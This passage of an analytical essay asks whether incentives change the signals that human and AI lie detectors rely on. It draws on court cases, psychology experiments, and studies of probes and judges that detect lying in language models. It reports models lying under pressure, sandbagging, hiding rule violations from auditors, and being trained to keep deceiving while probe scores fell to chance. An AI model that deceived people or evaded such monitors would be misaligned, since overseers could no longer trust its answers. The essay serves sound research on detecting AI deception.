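Bond and colleagues advise practitioners to give a lot of weight to a suspect's incentives and less to his behaviour, but they also point out that a man on trial for murder has a strong motive to deny it whether or not he did it. They concede that his incentives become fully clear only once somebody has independently found out the truth.

An incentive predicts what someone will say, but whether the statement is a lie depends on the facts. This is easy to miss in their experiment because the instructor told the judges whether the speaker really liked the course, so they could work out whether her claim would be a lie. If the instructor had said only that the speaker could leave by claiming to dislike chemistry, the judges could have predicted her claim but not whether it was true. Jurors in a murder trial can likewise predict that the defendant will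 deny the killing, but that doesn't help them decide whether he did it.

An American appeals court relied on this distinction in *United States v. Gaines* (2006). Police had found a gun in the back seat of a taxi carrying Prince Gaines, a convicted felon, who testified that it was not his. The trial judge told the jurors that his interest in the outcome "creates a motive for false testimony". The appeals court set aside his conviction and prohibited such instructions in future trials. Judge Gleeson explained that every defendant has a deep interest in the verdict, but only a guilty one has a motive to lie, because that same interest gives an innocent defendant a motive to tell the truth. Telling jurors that the defendant has a motive to lie therefore assumes that he is guilty, which is what they have to decide.

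Gleeson accepted that defendants often have a motive to lie, so the instruction might be accurate about most of them. But he objected that it undermined the presumption of innocence. Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible might reasonably start from how often defendants lie, but a juror has to decide on the evidence against this defendant.

The trial judge in the same case had also reasoned from the absence of a motive. Gaines's lawyer argued that the police had stopped the taxi illegally. A sergeant testified that he had seen through tinted windows, late at night, that the taxi had no safety partition. The judge accepted this, citing the sergeant's credible manner and the lack of any improper motive for the stop. But an officer who had made an illegal stop would have had a reason to conceal it, so whether the sergeant had a motive to lie depended on whether the stop was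 legal, which was the question in dispute. The appeals court found his account implausible enough to order a new hearing.

In 2022 the same court approved a more neutral jury instruction in *United States v. Jenkins*. The trial judge had told jurors that they could consider any witness's interest in the outcome but should not reject testimony merely because of that interest.

In *When to believe lies*, an essay published by IAI, Levine offers himself as an example of someone with no motive to lie, telling readers that honesty serves his interests well. That is probably true, but readers can't judge his honesty from this assurance, because a dishonest author would write the same thing.

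### What people do when they learn of a motive

People do not always treat a motive as proof of lying. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues, 2020), 300 people, nearly all students, read a woman's statement that a male coworker had tried to sexually assault her. One of the statement's three versions contained many features that are more common in genuine accounts than in invented ones, such as unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting, and the other two contained progressively fewer.

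Before reading the statement, some participants learned of a possible motive for a false accusation: the man had recently won a promotion that the woman had not, and the two had argued. Others learned that the two got on well and that she had won the promotion. A third group received no such information. The table shows the share of each group that judged the statement true.

| Version of the statement | No information | No apparent motive | Possible motive to lie |
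|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 82% | 94% | 88% |
| Medium | 88% | 91% | 59% |
| Sparse | 84% | 74% | 52% |

Participants who knew of a motive still believed the rich statement but were much more doubtful about the other two. Those with no information believed all three versions about equally, although their content ratings showed they had noticed at least some of the differences in quality. This fits Levine's view that people believe others by default until something makes them suspicious. It also suggests that suspicion made people pay more attention to an account's quality when deciding whether to believe it, which could make their judgments more accurate.

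The experiment couldn't show whether it did, because the accusation was fictional and there were no true and false versions to compare. The participants who learned of a motive also read that the man denied everything, which may have caused some of their doubt. The rich statement had 992 words and the sparse one 297, so participants may have trusted the rich one partly for its length.

A real victim could easily give a sparse statement and also have lost a promotion to her attacker. The lost promotion does not show whether the assault happened, but in this experiment, learning about it lowered belief in the sparse statement from 84% to 52%.

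A motive to lie is more useful as a reason to look for other evidence than as evidence of lying. Sánchez and Masip (2020) summarise research in which people recalled lies they had uncovered in everyday life. People had typically discovered these lies long afterwards, through other people's reports, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew. An investigator who learns that a witness has something to gain can check that witness's statement first. Checking does an honest witness much less harm than disbelieving her from the start.

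## Whether stronger incentives change what an AI lie detector must pick up

The question of how motivation affects cues to deception also applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models sometimes give false answers when a prompt rewards doing so, and researchers are building detectors to catch such lies. In many tests of these detectors, the model lies about trivia because it was told to. If stronger incentives change the signal a detector relies on, these tests are a poor guide to how well it will work when a model has more reason to lie.

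In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a falsehood. A model that gives the same wrong answer whether or not the prompt favours a falsehood is therefore mistaken rather than lying.

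Some AI lie detectors are judges, usually language models that read what another model wrote. This may include its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Other detectors are probes, classifiers that work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Most probes are weighted sums fitted to examples of lies and honest answers, much like the formulas that Hartwig and Bond studied. Those formulas combined about ten cues, but a single layer of even a small model produces thousands of numbers for each word, so a probe has many more chances to pick up something that merely accompanies lying.

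An incentive for a model can be a prompt that gives it a reason to answer falsely, such as one telling it that it is an estate agent who must sell a house to meet a target. It can also be training that rewarded false answers, and the model may then lie without any such prompt. Both differ somewhat from offering a student ten dollars, since a model told about a bonus never receives it. The main evidence that an incentive has worked is that the model lies more often.

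### Which human premises carry over

The leakage hypothesis depends on emotion, especially the fear of being caught, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model also has no body that might show signs of lying when its words don't.

Training usually rewards a model for its text and not for its activations, so the activations might show signs of deception that are missing from the text. That would support the analogy, but training can change activations too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to keep deceiving while a probe's scores fell to chance.

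Mental effort might carry over better, since a model that lies has to produce something other than its normal answer. If lying takes effort, the model might be less certain which word comes next, and probes might be detecting that uncertainty. Kumar tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Uncertainty did not account for the probes' good performance. Their scores correlated with it at 0.45 at most, and removing the part that uncertainty could explain hardly affected how well they worked. However, uncertainty about the next word is only one possible sign of effort.

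The premise that carries over most easily to AI is that the situation affects honest speakers as well as liars. A model's activations depend on all the text it has processed so far, so a prompt that mentions a bonus will change them whether the answer is true or false. This resembles context overshadowing, though it requires no emotion. The change matters for lie detection only if it affects the particular combination of activations that a probe measures.

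### Three effects of a stronger incentive

A stronger incentive could make a model lie more often, change the signal in each lie, or also change the signal in honest answers. These effects are easy to confuse because a detector looks better when the model lies more often, even if the signal stays the same.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. If 2% of answers are lies, 1,000 answers contain 20 lies and 980 honest answers. The detector flags 16 of the lies and 49 of the honest answers, so 25% of its flags are correct. If an incentive raises the share of lies to 40%, the same detector flags 320 of 400 lies and 30 of 600 honest answers, so 91% of its flags are correct. But its overall accuracy falls from about 95% to 89% because there are more lies to miss.

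The table adds the other two effects. It assumes that the detector's scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the cut-off stays fixed.

| Situation | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive, 2% lies | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Strong incentive, 40% lies, same signal | 80% | 5% | 91% |
| Strong incentive, 40% lies, scores for lies fall by half a standard deviation | 63% | 5% | 89% |
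| Strong incentive, 40% lies, all scores rise by half a standard deviation | 91% | 13% | 83% |

When the strong incentive lowers the scores for lies, the detector misses more than a third of them. No change of cut-off would fully restore its original performance, which was to catch 80% of lies and flag 5% of honest answers. When the incentive raises all scores, the detector catches more lies but also flags two and a half times as many honest answers. Raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation would then restore both original rates, as with the nervous speakers at the start. Someone who looked only at the alarms would wrongly conclude that the detector improves under every version of the strong incentive.

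### Do incentives make models lie more?

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, MASK, to measure how often models lie under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. People wrote prompts in which honesty about the fact conflicts with another goal. The researchers give the model one of these prompts, then ask about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones, they count it as a lie. They count evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs separately.

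Among ten widely used models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The researchers' labels were reasonably good, agreeing with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o after it answered whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

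A detector's alarms will be correct much more often on MASK than in ordinary use because lies are so common in MASK. If every response that wasn't a lie counted as honest, about 85% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 96% for Grok 2.

MASK does not show how the amount of pressure matters, because it pairs each fact with only one pressure prompt. Some of the prompts are also closer to orders than to incentives. Of the six types that *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists, one asks the model for disinformation and another asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies may just be following instructions, like a student telling a sanctioned lie.

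Other benchmarks compare the same tasks with and without an incentive. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, the rate of "active deception" was 49.9% with a neutral prompt, 55.6% with a reward and 68.5% under pressure. The rate of "passive deception" hardly changed. For one model, GLM-5.2, the active rate fell from 62.5% to 49.2% when it was offered a reward.

*DecepEval* (2026) found the opposite order in tasks where models used tools. Incentives produced the most deception in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the least in the seven non-DeepSeek models. Threats may work better in one kind of task and promises in another, or one benchmark's reward may be stronger than the other's. Nobody has a common scale for the strength of a prompt, so the two results cannot show whether gains or threats matter more.

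Both benchmarks at least add a condition to the same set of tasks. *AgentDecept* (2026) sorts deceptive behaviour by the type of pressure in the task, and finds that orders from an apparent authority account for the most cases in most models. But the number of tasks differs by type, and the paper warns that its counts do not show which type causes more deception.

An incentive to deceive barely changes how some models behave. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had 18 models send a message about their move in a simple game and then make the move. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a misleading message can benefit the sender. In Stag Hunt, both players gain by coordinating. Only four of the 18 models misreported their moves significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. An experimenter who used these payoffs as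 an incentive without checking their effect would usually be comparing two sets of messages with similar rates of deception.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, come closest to varying the size of an incentive while keeping everything else fixed. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, depending on the version, by crediting the colleague. Models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately, and were generally less likely to choose it as the cost rose. Models that reasoned before choosing were more honest.

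This shows that the size of a sum in a prompt can affect a model's choices even though the model receives no money. But the models chose between two options that people had labelled honest and deceptive, so a model could recommend a lie without telling one. Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether a lie detector works differently at $1,000 and $100,000.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a reader can predict the choice from the reasoning that precedes it. They removed the part of Gemma 3 27B's reasoning that revealed the decision and gave the rest to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance. That description understates what the reasoning reveals, because when Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time, in a sample where half the choices were deceptive.

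### Detecting the incentive instead of the lie

A lie detector may be picking up the prompts that produce lies rather than the lies themselves. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) raised this problem about their own probe in *Truth is Universal*. They trained it on activations from simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and tested it on answers that Llama 3 8B gave in role-play. Each of the 26 scenarios had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. The probe correctly classified 94% of the clear lies and clearly honest answers.

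The model mostly lied when it had an incentive and was mostly honest when it did not, so a probe that detected only the incentive would also have scored well. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked at honest answers to prompts with an incentive. A probe that detected only the incentive should have classified most of these as lies, but theirs correctly classified 82% of them on average. The researchers caution that there were only six such answers. If the probe got five of the six right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 36% to nearly 100%. The result is evidence that the probe did not respond only to the incentive, but six answers are too few to show whether incentives make false alarms more common. False alarms may have increased somewhat, since the probe correctly classified 97% of clearly honest answers overall.

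The incentive also varied with the facts. In the estate agent scenario, the agent with a sales target is selling a house with termites, while the agent without a target is selling one with no infestation. Both tell the buyer that they know of no bug problems.

| | No termites, so the answer is true | Termites, so the answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| No sales target | Tested | Missing |
| Sales target | Missing | Tested |

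The comparison lacks an honest agent with a target to meet. Like an innocent defendant, this agent has as much reason as the liar to give the same answer. A detector that flagged the honest agent's answer would be responding to the target rather than to a lie.

Kumar's results show how badly this can mislead. For one dataset, Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when told to lie, the models still answered correctly 29% to 41% of the time. In the two model sizes Kumar checked, the probe separated these correct answers from the honest set just as well as it separated the real lies.

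The probe had therefore learned to recognise the instruction, or something that goes with it. If half the prompts ask for lies and the probe flags every answer to them, only 59% to 71% of the answers it flags are false, despite the nearly perfect AUROC. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, which would still be useful to know. But the probe would get the same scores if it merely recognised the wording of the prompt.

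*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how well a detector can do by recognising only the instruction. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, such a detector agrees with the true labels at this rate:

½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

Here *d*ₕ is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and *d*ₗ is the share under the deceptive one. If the model never lies when instructed to be honest and always lies when instructed to deceive, the detector matches every label without detecting lying itself. With the rates of false answers in Kumar's data, and no lies under the honest instruction, the detector would be right 80% to 86% of the time.

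The formula applies equally to incentives. For the earlier example of 200 speakers, it gives 77.5% accuracy, the same as judging by the incentive alone. A detector that scores 77.5% on such a test may pick up no more information about lying than the judges had when they heard only what the instructor offered.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also includes a more direct check, a control in which the researchers inserted responses that stated no value and so contained no lie. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one. They cannot have been detecting a lie in the response, though the activations may have reflected a plan to lie later.

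*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) explained 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. The researchers infer that such probes capture an intent to deceive, whatever the lie is about. The result fits that explanation, but performance would also depend heavily on the system prompt if the probes responded mainly to instructions.

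### Stakes can leave their own signal

Probes can detect stakes even when nobody is lying. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On new kinds of conversation, the best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. One probe was too sensitive to particular words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

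If an AI lie detector is trained on lies from tense situations and honest answers from relaxed ones, it can do well just by detecting tension. It would then flag honest answers given in tense situations, where mistakes matter most.

McKenzie and colleagues also checked whether higher stakes go with more deception. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes in five kinds of deception dataset from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with how deceptive Llama's answers were. Higher stakes went with more deception in a dataset about lying and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). MASK and a role-play dataset showed no clear relation. In the fifth, where a model could conceal a possible rule violation from an auditor, higher stakes went with less deception. Llama apparently reported serious violations more often than minor ones.

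In MASK, the stakes ratings tracked whether a prompt applied pressure much more closely than whether the model lied. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have treated the pressure itself as a sign of high stakes. They call the overall relation between stakes and deception very unclear. Their definition of stakes is another reason for caution, because they rated how much harm a conversation might do to people, not how much a model would gain by lying. By this definition, an anxious patient's question has high stakes even if the prompt gives the model every reason to answer honestly.

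Even so, their results make it risky to use a detector on a model under pressure if developers tested the detector only in calm conditions. A probe may respond to pressure because pressure is easy to detect in the activations, and it would then raise more false alarms even if the model lied no more often.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

When a prompt asks a model to lie, the model's activations reflect the prompt's wording, but a model that lies because of its training may have no such prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the two kinds of lie. To study instructed lies, they had 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under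 a neutral prompt.

To study lies learned in training, the researchers made 13 models with hidden behaviours from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open model. One type does badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. Another acts as though the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, which suggests that it learned to believe the user is female and didn't just memorise the denial. The researchers looked for evidence of belief because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it, in which case it isn't lying. They found little evidence of hidden beliefs in most existing models of this kind.

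They tested four detectors. A chain-of-thought judge read the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt, which would have shown whether the model had been told to lie. The Apollo probe used activations from the answer. Their own Did-You-Lie probe used activations from the model's reply when asked whether it had just lied. A fourth detector asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

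| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | – | 0.82 |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were close to useless on the lies from training, even though the researchers retrained every probe for each model. The judge's 0.82 is flattering because of how Cooney and colleagues checked that the models held their hidden beliefs. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which favoured a judge that reads the reasoning. A model that lies without writing down its reasons would be harder for the judge to catch.

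The probes failed partly because of the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the Apollo probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, which is still well above chance, so its scores carried some information about these lies. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the best cut-off would give about 68% accuracy instead of 52%. Relying on a cut-off chosen under ordinary conditions is the same mistake as judging a tense witness by how calm people behave.

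The comparison changes the subject of the lie as well as its source, because the instructed lies concerned trivia while the others concerned the models' own behaviour. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues used prompts to make an ordinary model deny knowing the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly on these lies, so their main problem was with this kind of lie, whether it came from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe, however, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted denials, so training probably did weaken the signal it relies on. This is the best evidence so far that the reason for a model's lie can affect how detectable the lie is when its content stays much the same.

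Nobody rewarded these models for lying, however, so the result is not evidence about the strength of an incentive. The researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected answers that followed them, and trained the models to imitate those answers without the instructions. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that lies that emerge from other kinds of training may look different inside the model.

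Training a model with a reward does not guarantee more lies. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an untrained model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive. Rewarding the model for a good business outcome, or for deception itself, raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically clear. Some of the training made the lies more successful but hardly changed how the model expressed them. This is weak evidence that such training does little to change the signs of lying visible to a judge that reads text.

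A cue can also reverse between kinds of lie. Kumar applied probes trained on instructed lies about facts to lies from MASK. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.147, so the probe scored a lie higher than an honest answer only about 15% of the time. Reversing the probe's verdicts would have worked quite well, but a user would have had to know already that the signal had flipped. For the second-largest model, the AUROC was 0.753, so the signal's direction varied even within one family of models. The lies again differed in content as well as in the reason for them, so pressure may not have caused the reversal.

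### The experiment that is still missing

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the size of an incentive, keep the statement the same, and measure how a detector scores both lies and honest answers. Yuan and colleagues varied the size but tested no detector. Bürger and colleagues tested a detector but had almost no honest answers under an incentive, and Cooney and colleagues changed the source of the lie instead of how much it would gain. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on models' spontaneous lies and on their instructed lies, then tested each kind of probe on the other kind of lie, but this comparison did not include the size of the incentive either.

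*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses part of the right design. It tests models with hidden goals, both with and without a trigger, which is an earlier prompt connected with a goal. It compares the model's lies only with honest answers from the same condition, so a trigger that raised the scores of all answers equally would give the probe no advantage. If lies that followed a trigger were compared with honest answers that didn't, the probe could score well by detecting the trigger.

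In the estate agent scenario, researchers could tell a model that its commission on a sale is $100, $1,000 or $100,000, and that the house either has termites or does not. When the model says it knows of no bug problems, the words are the same in every condition, and only their truth and the incentive differ. The termite-free house would provide honest answers at every commission level, even if the model always lies about the termites. Because the prompts must differ in what they say about the house, the researchers would also need a control in which the model reads about the termites and says nothing false. Otherwise, a probe might do well just by detecting the word "termites".

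Researchers would then compare the gap between the detector's scores for lies and honest answers at each level of commission, using a detector built at the lowest level and left unchanged. A wider gap at $100,000 would be the nearest thing to leakage in a language model. If both sets of scores rose together, the detector would need only a new cut-off. The researchers would need the scores for honest answers to tell these two results apart.

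If a larger commission makes the model lie about more houses, the lies at $100,000 will include some it would not have told for $100, and these may be easier or harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the money. The researchers should therefore also limit the comparison to scenarios in which the model lies at every commission level, and report the additional lies separately.

The experiment would need many more honest answers than the six that Bürger and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 honest answers at each of two levels. These should come from different scenarios, because repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. That is a modest number to collect from a language model. Researchers could also give the same model every version of a scenario with no memory of the others, which is impossible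 with people.

Incentives from training would need a separate test. Researchers could train copies of one model with rewards of different sizes for the same false answer, and check that the copies with larger rewards lie more often. They would also need copies that received the same rewards for a true answer, to show how much of any change in the signal came from training rather than lying.
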